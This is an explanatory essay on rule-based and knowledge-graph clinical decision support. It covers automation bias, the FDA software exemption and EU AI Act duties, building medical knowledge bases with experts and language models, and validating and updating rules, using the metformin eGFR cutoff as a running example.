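Automation bias, a term used in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. It can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because no program flagged it. A derivation can help only with the first kind of mistake, because when a program gives no warning, as with the metformin rule at an eGFR of 38, the doctor has no derivation to read.

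*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports that 17 of 22 interviewees worried about AI that is wrong but sounds certain. A consultant surgeon thought a junior doctor might not feel able to question such an answer. A derivation could make this easier, because it is simpler to tell a superior that a potassium result is from last year than to say you don't trust the program.

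Finding each mistake also takes more checking as a system improves. Suppose a derivation takes 30 seconds to check. If one recommendation in 10 is wrong, a doctor who checks perfectly will find a mistake every five minutes on average. If one in 100 is wrong, finding each mistake will take 50 minutes. A busy doctor might reasonably stop checking a very accurate system, and would then miss its rare mistakes.

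Alert fatigue pushes doctors the other way, towards ignoring good advice. If most drug alerts are technically correct but don't matter for the patient, doctors get used to dismissing them and may dismiss the metformin warning too. A derivation doesn't help if the doctor closes the alert without reading it. A larger knowledge base can make the problem worse, since each added contraindication may set off more alerts.

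This evidence suggests that derivations would be better than heat maps at exposing a bad rule, because a doctor can reject "over 80, so probably pneumonia" at a glance. They would probably be less useful for exposing a bad fact. If a language model misreads an eGFR of 27 as 72, the line "eGFR = 72" looks normal, and the doctor would have to open the laboratory results to catch the error. Doctors will probably give short derivations more attention than long ones, and give all of them less in an emergency. A derivation might also make wrong advice more persuasive, as the ranked list seems to have done.

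A rule also helps by showing what would have changed its conclusion. The metformin warning, for example, would disappear at an eGFR of 30. The imaging review describes an experiment with 118 people in which such "what if" explanations did better than two other methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants weren't medical experts, though, and greater trust doesn't show that people catch errors. A proper test would give doctors a realistic time limit and plant mistakes in the rules for some cases and in the facts for others.

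### Checking afterwards

Some people read explanations days or years after the program gave them. A hospital may want to know why its doctors keep dismissing an alert, a developer may look for the entry that caused a mistake, and a court may need to establish what the program showed a doctor on a particular day. These readers have more time than the doctor did and can often compare many cases. They also need details that would distract a doctor at the bedside, such as the version of the rules and what the doctor did next.

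Derivations help hospitals and developers find and correct faulty rules. If doctors dismiss 95 of every 100 metformin warnings, the hospital can look up the facts behind those warnings and may find that most relied on an eGFR measured during a past infection. The developer can then correct the rule, rerun old cases and list every patient whose advice would have been different. The hospital must save the rules used for each warning, because a derivation produced with today's rules may not match what the doctor saw.

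Heat maps may also be more useful to a developer than to a doctor. Each clinician in the respiratory failure experiment saw only three cases with biased predictions. A developer who compared the maps for several hundred patients over 80 would have a much better chance of noticing that they highlighted the bones.

Clinicians can easily read a language model's written reasons at the bedside, but those reasons are less useful to an auditor, who can learn more by rerunning the model with one fact changed. The rerun requires the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same retrieved documents, and is impossible if the company has withdrawn the model. Citations mainly help readers check whether the advice was sound.

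A court might also care about an explanation that wasn't faithful to how the model reached its answer. If the issue is whether a doctor acted reasonably, the text the doctor saw on the screen is what matters.

### The American exemption

The FDA regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and software that supports medical decisions can count as a device. Since 2016, the law has exempted software that meets four conditions. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set them out for the FDA:

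1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

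The FDA's current guidance, from January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions but isn't legally binding. A program that fails the first condition is a device, however good its explanations are. Such programs include software that analyses X-rays or skin images, and a system like DeepRare when it analyses DNA.

The metformin rule fits the exemption well. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a warning against giving certain beta blockers to people with asthma. For the fourth condition, the agency recommends identifying the inputs, describing in plain language how the program works and how well it did in tests, and pointing out missing data. It also says doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the patient's data match the criteria in a guideline. A two-line derivation with a link to the current label would provide much of this information.

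Whether the FDA regulates a program as a device can depend on what the program shows doctors about its sources. Two programs in the agency's examples use a database of clinical studies to rank drugs, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is exempt from regulation as a device because it gives doctors the full reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression program does none of this, so the FDA considers it a device.

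Statistical models can qualify too, since the guidance lists machine learning among the acceptable methods. In another example, developers trained a program on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The program is a device because doctors can't tell which information it used, which variables mattered most, or whether the developers tested it on separate data. A developer could supply all of this information without writing any medical rules.

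Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the user is unlikely to have time to review anything. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it prints a perfect derivation. MYCIN would probably be one too, despite its WHY and HOW commands, because it advises on meningitis, a medical emergency. Faruq and Deoras give a non-urgent example, a program that recommends one specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and recent treatment. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against this program if that antibiotic is the only appropriate option.

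The exemption relies on doctors to catch mistakes that an FDA review might have caught. But the condition is met if doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, even if they don't, and the experiments give little reason to assume that they will.

### The European AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Medical software can fall into this category in two ways. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to safety laws, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) names medical devices among them. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and the triage of emergency patients.

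The EU AI Act's duties include risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*. The Act also requires automatic logs, which would help an auditor, and output that users can interpret. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed all these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems covered by Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

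Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask whoever used a high-risk system to explain its role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when a decision based on the system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Someone whom an emergency triage program placed too low in the queue might therefore be able to use it, but a patient harmed by metformin advice could not if the software is high-risk only as a medical device.

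Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*; the July regulation didn't postpone it. However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right to an explanation before then. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision. An essay from the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that the right will have limited practical effect beside the similar one in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

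Because a derivation already lists the facts and rules behind the triage decision, it would make such a request easier for a hospital to answer. Otherwise the Act does little to favour symbolic systems. The July regulation gives them their own code, AIH 0101, but the codes only determine which kinds of AI an outside body may assess. A product in which a language model reads the notes and a rule engine decides might need an assessor approved for both kinds, which could be harder to find. Very simple software may have an advantage. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a lone metformin alert might not count as AI, though it could still be a medical device.

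### A language model with citations

Suppose a company sells a language model that reads a patient's record, advises against metformin and cites the label. The FDA's guidance doesn't discuss language models, but its general conditions suggest that to qualify for the exemption, the company would have to show the doctor:

- which information from the record the model received, and what was missing
- the current label, and how an eGFR of 27 meets its criterion for a contraindication
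- what data the developers relied on, and how the system performed in clinical tests

The model would also have to draw on well-understood and accepted sources, which could rule out an open web search. Describing the data may be the hardest part, because a company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model often doesn't know what that model was trained on. In Europe, if the same product counted as a high-risk medical device, it would face all the high-risk duties from August 2028, whether or not it provided citations.

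The mammogram example suggests that the FDA wants doctors to know what really influenced a recommendation, but the guidance doesn't specify how to test this. A model that had copied the renal team's decision from the notes could still display the eGFR and the label. The doctor could confirm that the advice was right for this patient, but the next patient's notes might not mention such a decision. Leaving the decision to a rule would avoid this problem.

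## Building the medical knowledge

A system can apply a rule about metformin only if someone has written that rule. The fourth premise of the case for explicit knowledge is that people can write down the knowledge that medicine needs and keep it correct. The developers of early expert systems found it harder to write down this knowledge than to program the reasoning, and called the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

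Medical knowledge is hard to write down partly because doctors know more than they can state. Clancey noticed that experts often couldn't say why a rule they followed was right. A paediatrician who sees at a glance that a child is seriously ill may not be able to list the signs. Rules also interact, so anyone who adds one has to know which others it affects. MYCIN's 450 rules make about 101,000 pairs (450 × 449 / 2), although most pairs have nothing to do with each other. Coverage grows slowly because developers usually start with common diseases, and each later addition takes about as much work but helps fewer patients.

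INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for internal medicine, gives an idea of how much work it takes to build a medical knowledge base. Jack Myers, Harry Pople and Randolph Miller developed it at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s. Each disease had a profile that listed its findings and rated each one on two main scales: how strongly the finding suggested the disease (0 to 5) and how often patients with the disease had it (1 to 5). By 1982 the team had covered some 500 diseases, or roughly three-quarters of internal medicine. This took about 15 person-years, or about a week and a half of one person's time per disease.

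A week and a half of work produced a fairly shallow description of a disease. The profiles left out how a disease develops over time, and the developers listed the program's inability to reason about time among its main faults. After about four decades of work, DXplain now covers more than five times as many diseases, but its profiles still have gaps.

### Whose judgement goes in

When experts disagree, the person writing a rule has to choose between their views. The specialists who judged MYCIN's prescriptions split evenly over one case of meningitis, so half of them would have objected whichever view the rule followed.

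Watson for Oncology had this problem on a larger scale. Specialists at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, taught IBM's program which treatments to recommend, partly by choosing treatments for made-up patients. IBM then sold the program to hospitals in other countries. Its advice reflected what those specialists would do with the drugs, budgets and patients they were used to. Oncologists in Japan and South Korea, for example, often treat stomach cancer with S-1, an oral drug that the FDA hasn't approved, so a specialist in New York would have had little reason to recommend it.

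Other cancer decision systems share Watson's problem. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 systematic review, lists socioeconomic factors and differences between guidelines among the obstacles to using these systems routinely. It also found that they can help less experienced clinicians, which is a fair argument for using a leading hospital's judgement in places with few specialists. But the doctors there need to know that they are getting a judgement and not a trial result. The people who write an explicit rule can record this in its provenance.

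Researchers often tested Watson by measuring its rate of agreement with a hospital's own cancer team. A low rate could mean that the program was wrong, the team was wrong, or both treatments were reasonable. The rate alone can't show whether the New York specialists' judgement was good.

### Three sources of knowledge

Developers no longer have to start from interviews with experts. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* sorts its 21 studies by where their knowledge came from, and finds six to eight for each of three sources:

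| Source | Main cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write it | Specialists' time, such as the 18 months for the cancer staging rules | Gaps, and one group's opinions presented as general knowledge |
| Existing ontologies and databases | Matching names and definitions across sources | Inherited mistakes, such as the wrong link for eGFR, and content collected for another purpose |
| Language models extract it from text | Checking the output | False relations, lost conditions and omissions |

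Turning a clinical guideline into rules by hand, as the Texas group did for heart failure, belongs in the first row. The largest knowledge graphs mostly belong in the second. SPOKE, which Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues describe, combines 41 databases and 11 ontologies and connects millions of entities. No team could write that much by hand, or check most of it after merging the databases.

The sources overlap in practice. A language model can extract facts, a program can link them to an existing ontology, and an expert can review the result. Extraction has changed the amount of work most, because producing a draft now takes little effort and people mainly have to check it.

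### Extracting a fact, step by step

In *Large Language Model–Driven Knowledge Graph Construction in Sepsis Care* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to help build a sepsis graph from guidelines, review articles, a biomarker database and the records of about 10,000 patients at three hospitals in western China. The procedure below broadly follows theirs, except for the fourth step, which is general good practice. The example is a sentence that might come from the metformin label: "Metformin is contraindicated in patients with an eGFR below 30."

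1. **Find the entities.** The model marks "metformin" and "eGFR below 30". If it marks only "eGFR", the cutoff is already lost.
2. **Link them to concepts.** A program matches each phrase to an entry in a standard vocabulary. Yang and colleagues used the UMLS, in which "hypertension" becomes "Hypertensive disease". At this step the kidney test could turn into the growth factor receptor.
3. **Extract the relation.** The prompt gives the model a list of permitted relations and asks for triples. The sepsis graph has eight relations, including "has symptom", "caused by" and "recommended medication", but none for contraindications. With that list, the model would have to drop the metformin sentence or force it into the wrong relation.
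4. **Keep the source sentence.** A reviewer who sees the triple beside the sentence can check it in seconds. Without the sentence, the reviewer has to rely on memory or search for the evidence again.
5. **Merge duplicates.** "HF" and "heart failure" should become one entity. Yang and colleagues had a program match names automatically if their similarity was at least 0.85, and people reviewed the doubtful cases below that. The danger above the threshold is a pair like hyperkalaemia and hypokalaemia (too much and too little potassium), which look alike and mean opposite things.
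6. **Review the result.** An expert accepts, corrects or deletes each triple.

The finished graph has 1,894 entities and 2,021 relations. At one minute per relation, one reviewer could check all the relations in about 34 hours. At the same rate, PrimeKG's 4 million connections would take one person about 37 years of full-time work, so people can check only a sample of a graph that large.

### What the scores measure

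GPT-4 scored an F1 of 76.8 out of 100 in the sepsis study. The formula uses precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Precision here was 77.7% and recall was 75.8%. If an expert marked 100 entities in a set of notes, the model would find about 76 of them and add about 22 that the expert hadn't marked. The formula gives more weight to the lower of the two figures, so a model can't score well by marking every word or by marking only the one word it is sure of.

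The review gives 76.8 as the score for extracting relations, but according to the methods section of Yang and colleagues, the test measured how well the system found entities in the records of 61 patients, which one medical expert had labelled. The test therefore covers only the first of the six steps, and the paper gives no separate score for relations.

The most worrying mistakes were in the relations. GPT-4 produced "Sepsis caused by exercise", and it recommended a cholesterol test for sepsis. Yang and colleagues added a manual review to catch such errors. They don't explain how the two errors arose, but hospital records are an obvious possible source. A note might mention that a patient fell ill after exercise, and a hospital might measure cholesterol in many patients for unrelated reasons. The graph's definitions make the second kind of mistake easy, because "recommended laboratory tests"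 covers routine tests associated with sepsis, and "recommended medication" covers drugs used in treating it. A model that treats what doctors did as what they recommend makes the same mistake as the network trained on metformin prescriptions, but here the result looks like a medical fact.

Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5 on the same records and GPT-4 scored 71.3, a large gain in one generation, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Giving GPT-4 a few worked examples also raised its score to 76.8.

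Extraction works better when the task is only to find other names for known concepts. A radiologist may write "lung nodule", for instance, where a standard vocabulary has "pulmonary nodule". The review says a study used GPT-4 to expand RadLex, a standard vocabulary for radiology, from 40,000 to 55,000 terms. But Yee, in *LLM outperforms RadLex for expanding terms in radiology reports*, reports that the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate alternatives for 40,000 terms already in RadLex, and that it added 208,465 variants in wording or spelling and 69,918 synonyms.

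The team tested the longer list of synonyms on chest CT reports from South Korea, Spain, Turkey and the United States. Compared with RadLex's own list, it raised recall from 64% to 81.6% and lowered precision from 100% to 94.8%. That trade-off suits a researcher who wants to find every report of a nodule, but it is less attractive if a wrong match triggers an alert. The expansion added only names, not medical claims, and a false synonym is usually easier to spot than a false causal claim.

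### Errors along a path

Errors compound along a path through a graph, as they do in a rule that needs several concepts. If each connection has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a path of three connections is right 0.9³ = 73% of the time. A path of four, like the one TxGNN gave for amyl nitrite, is right 66% of the time.

Errors in a real graph are seldom independent. If a program links one entity to the wrong concept, every connection that depends on that link is wrong too. If three connections are each 90% reliable, the chance that all three are right ranges from 70%, when their errors never coincide, to 90%, when they always do. Independent errors would give 73%, which is close to the worst case.

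However, the paths a program shows people may be less reliable than the average path. Drug repurposing programs search for links that nobody has noticed, and a false connection often joins unrelated things. If "sepsis caused by exercise" stayed in a graph, every gene and drug connected with exercise would have a short path to sepsis. Some of these paths would look new because they are false. It makes sense for reviewers to check the connections that many suggested paths run through before checking a random sample.

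### Mistakes of omission

Language models can also draft or update whole decision pathways. *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Matches Expert Algorithms in Cancer* (2026) reports a November 2026 evaluation in which AI reliably updated the pathways for pain, fatigue and depression in people with cancer and matched the experts' recommendations. The AI made errors by leaving things out, but it did not give unsafe advice.

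That is encouraging, and updating a pathway is one of the more tedious jobs in maintaining a knowledge base. But omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A reviewer can spot a wrong dose by comparing each line of a draft with its source sentence, but to spot a missing line, they have to reread the whole guideline and check whether each sentence should have produced a rule. An omission can also be dangerous if it removes a warning. For example, a pain pathway that leaves out the exception for kidney failure gives correct advice for most patients but harmful advice for those with kidney failure.

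*Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology*, a September 2026 article, similarly notes that language models can extract who a recommendation applies to and what action it recommends, which is enough to draft a rule. It adds that the models' treatment decisions in common hypertension scenarios were still less accurate and less safe than those of experts. That result does not measure extraction, and the article warns that peer-reviewed research is unlikely to keep up with new models. For now, it seems reasonable to have a model write the first draft and two people check it, one against the draft's sources and the other against the full guideline.

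### What a triple loses

Even a perfect extractor can't put into a triple what a triple has no room for. One of the worked examples in the prompt for the sepsis graph shows how much can go missing. Its text says that about a third of adults with acute heart failure may develop fungal infections, mainly from *Candida albicans*. It adds that a slow heartbeat can occur relatively late, and that in a minority of cases the heart stops. The model answer is:

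`(AHF, complications, sinus bradycardia)`

`(AHF, complications, fungal infection)`

`(fungal infection, biomarker, Candida albicans)`

The first two triples omit how often the complications occur and when. The third labels the fungus a biomarker of the infection, although the text describes it as the cause and the permitted relations included "pathogenesis". The triples also leave out cardiac arrest, the most serious complication. A model that follows this example faithfully will drop the same kinds of detail from other texts.

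Doses, timing, severity and exceptions all have this problem, and treatment decisions often depend on them. One remedy is a hyper-relational graph, which attaches further details to a triple. Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues describe a system for treating high blood pressure that uses such a graph, built from Chinese guidelines. The added detail means more work, because the extractor has to attach each number and condition to the right fact, and the reviewer has to check that it did.

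Negative findings are hard for a different reason. A program that overlooks the word "no" in "no fever" records the opposite of what the doctor wrote, while one that skips the whole phrase treats a patient who has no fever like one whose temperature nobody took. Singh points out that several recent diagnostic systems don't represent absent symptoms. Singh's own system, NSIDDx, gives each symptom a value of +1 if the patient has it, −1 if the patient denies it and 0 if the record doesn't mention it. A denied symptom then counts against any disease whose profile includes it.

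### Diseases and patients with little written about them

Singh also gives a rough measure of how much the existing sources cover. In a benchmark of 3,562 published reports of uncommon cases, only about 700 (20%) have a diagnosis that matches the name of a disease in PrimeKG or in the two ontologies that NSIDDx uses. Many of the other diagnoses are probably in these sources under different names, but a program can't use those entries unless it can match the names.

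A matching name is not enough either. In 250 of the cases that did match, ranking diseases by their listed symptoms put the right one in the top five only 8% of the time, even by a lenient measure that also accepts similar names. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 73.6%. Singh attributes the poor result to disease profiles that list too few symptoms. Short profiles can also distort the scores from one of NSIDDx's two formulas. It gave a perfect score to a form of intellectual disability that accounted for only one of a patient's 14 findings, and 0.625 to a genetic disorder that accounted for 12. The first disease's profile was so short that a single match completed it. The second formula, which also penalises a disease for the findings it leaves unexplained, reversed the order.

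Thin profiles are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Exomiser also relies on the Human Phenotype Ontology, and it did much better on the cases that Reese and colleagues collected. Those cases were already coded in the ontology's terms and involved genetic diseases, which its curators have described most carefully. The ontology seems to serve patients with genetic diseases much better than it serves others.

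Gaps in medical knowledge graphs reflect what researchers study and publish. Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues find that many of these graphs cover a single disease or specialty and draw on few sources. The articles used for the sepsis graph came from a search for guidelines and reviews from 2020 to 2023 with "sepsis" in the title, and the patients came from one region. GPT-4 also misread traditional Chinese medicine terms, such as "Qi deficiency", that doctors in that region might well see in patients' notes.

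Some of the missing knowledge exists only in doctors' experience, and interviews could recover part of it. Some doesn't exist at all, partly because trials often leave out pregnant women and frail older people. A language model can read every guideline on the five conditions of Boyd's hypothetical patient in minutes, but it can't extract a tested treatment plan for all five together if nobody has tested one.

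## Validating the knowledge and keeping it current

A team with a set of medical rules has to check whether they are right while medicine keeps changing. Verification means checking that a knowledge base is consistent and does what its specification says. *Expert System Verification and Validation* cites a common summary of verification, "building the system right". Validation means checking that the knowledge is true to medicine and leads to good decisions for real patients. A program can do much of the verification but very little of the validation.

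### What a program can check

ONCOCIN, another Stanford expert system, advised doctors on chemotherapy for patients in trials of experimental treatments. While its knowledge base was still growing, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), described a program that checked the rules. It gathered all the rules that set the same value in the same context, listed every combination of their conditions, and looked for four problems:

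- conflict, where two rules apply to the same patient but reach different conclusions
- redundancy, where two rules apply to the same patient and reach the same conclusion
- subsumption, where one rule is a narrower version of another
- missing rules, where no rule covers a combination

One of the tables covered the dose of the cancer drug Cytoxan, based on the eight combinations of three yes-or-no conditions: whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. The checker found a conflict, a redundancy and two gaps, all involving patients whose blood counts called for a lower dose. In the conflict, only one of the two rules lowered the dose because of the counts.

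Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987), in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, added checks for circular chains of rules and for conclusions that a program can never reach. A made-up set of metformin rules shows the main kinds of error:

`A: IF eGFR < 30 THEN metformin = stop`

`B: IF eGFR < 45 AND taking metformin THEN metformin = reassess`

`C: IF eGFR >= 45 THEN metformin = allowed`

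`D: IF acidosis risk = high THEN kidney disease = severe`

`E: IF kidney disease = severe THEN acidosis risk = high`

`F: IF kidney disease = end-stage THEN refer to specialist`

Rules A and B conflict for a patient who takes metformin and has an eGFR of 27. No rule covers someone with an eGFR of 38 who doesn't take the drug yet. Rules D and E are circular, so a program that works backwards from a question could loop through them forever. Rule F can never apply, because nothing sets kidney disease to "end-stage".

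An expert still has to judge the results. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe point out in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* that only a conflict is certain to be an error. A redundant rule does no harm if the program stops at the first rule that applies, but a program that uses certainty factors will count the same evidence twice. A missing combination may be impossible, such as a pregnant man. Each extra yes-or-no condition also doubles the number of combinations in a table, so 20 conditions give more than a million. Even so, the checker found rules that ONCOCIN's cancer specialist had overlooked, and the specialists found its tables easier to read than the rules one by one.

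### Consistent but wrong

The following rules would pass every one of these checks:

`IF male AND creatinine >= 1.5 THEN metformin = contraindicated`

`IF male AND creatinine < 1.5 THEN metformin = allowed`

`IF female AND creatinine >= 1.4 THEN metformin = contraindicated`

`IF female AND creatinine < 1.4 THEN metformin = allowed`

Exactly one rule applies to each patient with a creatinine result. The cutoffs, in mg/dL, are those The Medical Letter (2016) gives for the old metformin label, so the rules also match their specification. But creatinine alone is a poor guide to kidney function. By the 2021 equation, a 40-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.6 has an eGFR of about 56. He can't get metformin under these rules, though the current label allows it. An 80-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.3 has an eGFR of about 42. She can start metformin under the rules, though the current label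 recommends against starting it at that eGFR.

Comparing the rules with the label would catch a mistyped cutoff, but here the label itself was the problem. As with SNOMED CT's finger amputations, only someone with medical knowledge could have noticed the error.

### A complete trace for every patient

A recent knowledge-graph engine passed much larger checks of this kind. Das (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, started with an existing program that scores patients for dengue, malaria and influenza. The engine turns the program's output into a trace, in which each step lists its premises, the rule, the conclusion and a reason or source. All 20,160 exported traces, three for each of 6,720 patients, were complete, with none of these items missing. Das states that the results establish auditability, "not clinical correctness or utility".

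The checks were still useful because they found 3,036 records in which one file marked a measurement as observed while another marked it as missing. The engine reads the first file, but other software that relied on the second might have recommended a test the patient had already had. All the mismatches followed three patterns, which makes them easy to trace to their source.

A complete trace can still contain a wrong number. The underlying program gives a "hallmark" sign of a disease a weight of 0.85 and a "major" sign a weight of 0.70. If 0.85 were far too high, every trace that used it would still show the weight accurately and count as complete.

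*Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (Das, 2026) reports how accurate the underlying program was in six groups of patients. The sizes of five of these groups add up to exactly 6,720, so the traces almost certainly describe the same people. Accuracy ranged from 99.6% in a group whose records included specific dengue tests to 55.8% in a group with mostly routine blood counts. In the blood-count group, 1,042 of the 1,523 patients had dengue, so a program that diagnosed dengue in everyone would have been right 68.4% of the time.

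This accuracy figure comes from a later step that sorts patients into two clusters, so it doesn't directly test the scores that the traces explain. The blood counts may also contain too little information for any method to work well. A simple statistical model trained on known cases from this group reached only 60% accuracy on held-out patients. Even so, the traces for all 1,523 patients would have looked complete to a reader.

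### Four ways to validate

Expert review is the least demanding way to validate knowledge, and it works well for catching absurd rules. *Semantics-based plausible reasoning to extend the knowledge coverage of medical knowledge bases* describes a program that filled gaps in its knowledge base by inferring new rules from patients' data. An expert rejected several of these rules as medically invalid, including some that drew conclusions about physical signs from fatigue or loss of appetite alone.

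Experts are less reliable on rules that merely look reasonable, and high agreement between them can mean little. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of a set of rules. If they decided at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If the reviewers actually agree on 85% of the rules, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, which is barely better than chance on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The rules they disagree about are worth discussing, because the disagreement may reflect a real split in the profession, like the one among MYCIN's judges.

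Retrospective testing runs the system on past cases. It can expose mistakes that no reviewer thought of, as it did with DXplain's faulty disease profiles, but it seldom tests rules that apply to few patients. If a rule applies to one patient in 500, a random sample of 300 cases has about a 55% chance of including no such patient (0.998³⁰⁰). Testers therefore need to select some cases to which these rules apply. Past cases also can't show what would have happened if the doctor had followed different advice.

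In silent running, the system receives live data from current patients, but its advice doesn't affect their care. This exposes practical problems that don't appear in a cleaned-up dataset, such as late results or a laboratory changing its units. Some laboratories similarly test the rules that decide which results can be released without a manual check. The software in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* labels a new rule "Pending Verification" and shows staff its decision on each report. Staff judge whether the decision is correct, and the software prompts them to delete the rule if it isn't.

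Only a prospective trial can show whether patients are better off. Researchers would usually randomise hospitals or wards, because a doctor who has learned from one warning may treat the next patient differently even without a warning. The trial must be very large if the harm is rare. If a dangerous reaction affected one patient in 10,000 each year and a rule halved that, a one-year trial with 100,000 patients in each group would have about ten cases without the rule and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a more practical trial, researchers would count how many patients with an eGFR below 30 still get metformin, and rely on other evidence that this is harmful.

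Neuro-symbolic systems have mostly been validated with only the first two methods. All 21 studies in *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* included some human evaluation, though usually of the system's outputs rather than its rules. Nine tested their system on data from an independent source. The review classes every study as retrospective, experimental or methodological, lists no prospective trial, and calls for studies that measure prevented errors and patient safety. An older rule-based program for acute heart patients had the same gap. According to *The iOSC3 System*, its developers verified and validated the program but left measuring its effect on care to a future clinical study.

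A trial also validates only the version researchers tested. If the developers change 50 rules during the trial, the result may not apply to the system hospitals end up using.

### How the metformin rule changed

The FDA replaced the creatinine cutoffs for metformin in April 2016, after doctors petitioned it in 2012 and 2013. It relied partly on safety studies published between 2002 and 2012. A knowledge base that followed the label exactly would therefore have been wrong for some patients for years, even though it was up to date. Silvio Inzucchi, one of the petitioners, estimated that the change would make 780,000 to 1.6 million more Americans eligible for the drug, according to diaTribe's *Metformin is Safe for Over 1 Million More People*.

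To follow this change, developers had to rewrite the rule. The next change left the rule untouched and altered the number it received. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended that laboratories immediately adopt a new equation that estimates the eGFR without using race, as ADLM's *Improving Equity in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* recounts. Here is what the switch does to two 70-year-old men, calculated with the published equations:

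| Patient | Creatinine | eGFR, 2009 equation | eGFR, 2021 equation | Rule with a cutoff of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 2.40 | 31 | 28 | now contraindicates metformin |
| Non-Black man | 2.25 | 28 | 31 | no longer contraindicates it |

Neither man's kidneys have changed, and nobody has edited the rule. A developer who watched only for new labels and guidelines would have seen no reason to retest the rule.

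Few patients are this close to the cutoff. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (2025) reports that the share of patients ineligible for metformin at one diabetes centre rose from 8.02% to 8.36%, or about one more patient in 300. The numbers are larger across the whole US and many drugs. Physician's Weekly summarises a projection that the new equation could lower medication doses for 222,000 Black adults and reverse dose reductions for 1.47 million others.

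The switch has also been uneven. About two-thirds of American clinical laboratories had adopted the new equation by July 2026, according to an interview in HCPLive (2026). A hospital that uses two laboratories could get 31 from one and 28 from the other for the same blood sample. A program that looks for declining kidney function could mistake a change of equation for a real decline. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* advises laboratories to identify the equation behind each result, and a program needs that information as much as a doctor does.

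### Keeping up with new guidelines

Guidelines change, as drug labels do. The 2013 heart-failure guideline, for example, came too early to include SGLT2 inhibitors. If a round of revisions affected one recommendation in five, a knowledge base of 450 rules, the size of MYCIN's, would need about 90 changes. Some would require judgement. When a new version omits a recommendation, the committee may have decided that it was wrong or merely that it was no longer worth stating, so an editor would have to investigate each omission.

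Recommendations based on several randomised trials will probably last longer than those based on expert opinion, so it makes sense for maintainers to first review the rules based on opinion.

Someone has to keep validating and updating the knowledge after the original project ends, and often nobody does. *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology*, a 2014 review, records that five of the systems it lists were last updated between 2004 and 2009.

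### Recording where a fact came from and when it applied

Maintainers can only update a fact efficiently if they know its history. Here is what a careful knowledge base might store about the metformin rule, with invented dates for one hospital:

| | Old rule (men) | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | contraindicated if creatinine ≥ 1.5 | contraindicated if eGFR < 30 |
| Source | US label before the revision | FDA notice of 8 April 2016 |
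| Official until or from | until 8 April 2016 | from 8 April 2016 |
| In use at this hospital | until 1 June 2016 | from 1 June 2016 |

The last two rows differ because the hospital took almost two months to update its program. A researcher studying whether patients got the right treatment in May 2016 needs the official rule for that month, while a court needs the one the program was using. If the editor had overwritten the old rule, neither could find the information they need.

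*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) applies the same idea to patients' records. Users can query its graph as of a past date. When the system withholds an answer, the graph stores the reason, so nobody later mistakes the withheld answer for missing data. The study used only synthetic data.

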